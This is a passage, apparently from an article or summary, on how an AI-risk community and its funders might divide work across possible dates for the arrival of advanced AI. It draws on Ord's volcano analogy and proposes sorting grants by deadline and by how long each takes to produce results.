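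If everyone followed the same weights without considering what others were doing, too many people might choose the same period. Ord argues that the community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise in whatever they are best placed to do. In his example, a town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, when there would be no time for anything else. Because the eruption might be ten years away, the town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, but no single resident has to do both.

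A community can't protect itself against early AI by funding many different slow projects. If AI arrives in 2028, it will cut short the new institutes, books and ten-year careers all at once, so the only real hedge is to fund some work that would be finished by then. For individuals, the risk is losing years they can't get back if their project becomes obsolete. Ord warns that people imagine this regret so vividly that they avoid slow projects even when those are the better bet. Funders could make slow projects easier to take on by promising to support people whose work becomes obsolete.

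Nobody seems to know how the community's effort is divided now. Ord suspects that too much of it is aimed at early arrival, while Coefficient Giving's author doubts that the split is far from what the weighted figures imply. Delaney suggests that someone analyse the split. A funder could start by sorting its own grants by the latest date at which each would still be useful and by how long each takes to produce results. If 70% of the money would be wasted unless AI arrived before 2029, even the multipliers that most favour early work would justify moving some of it.
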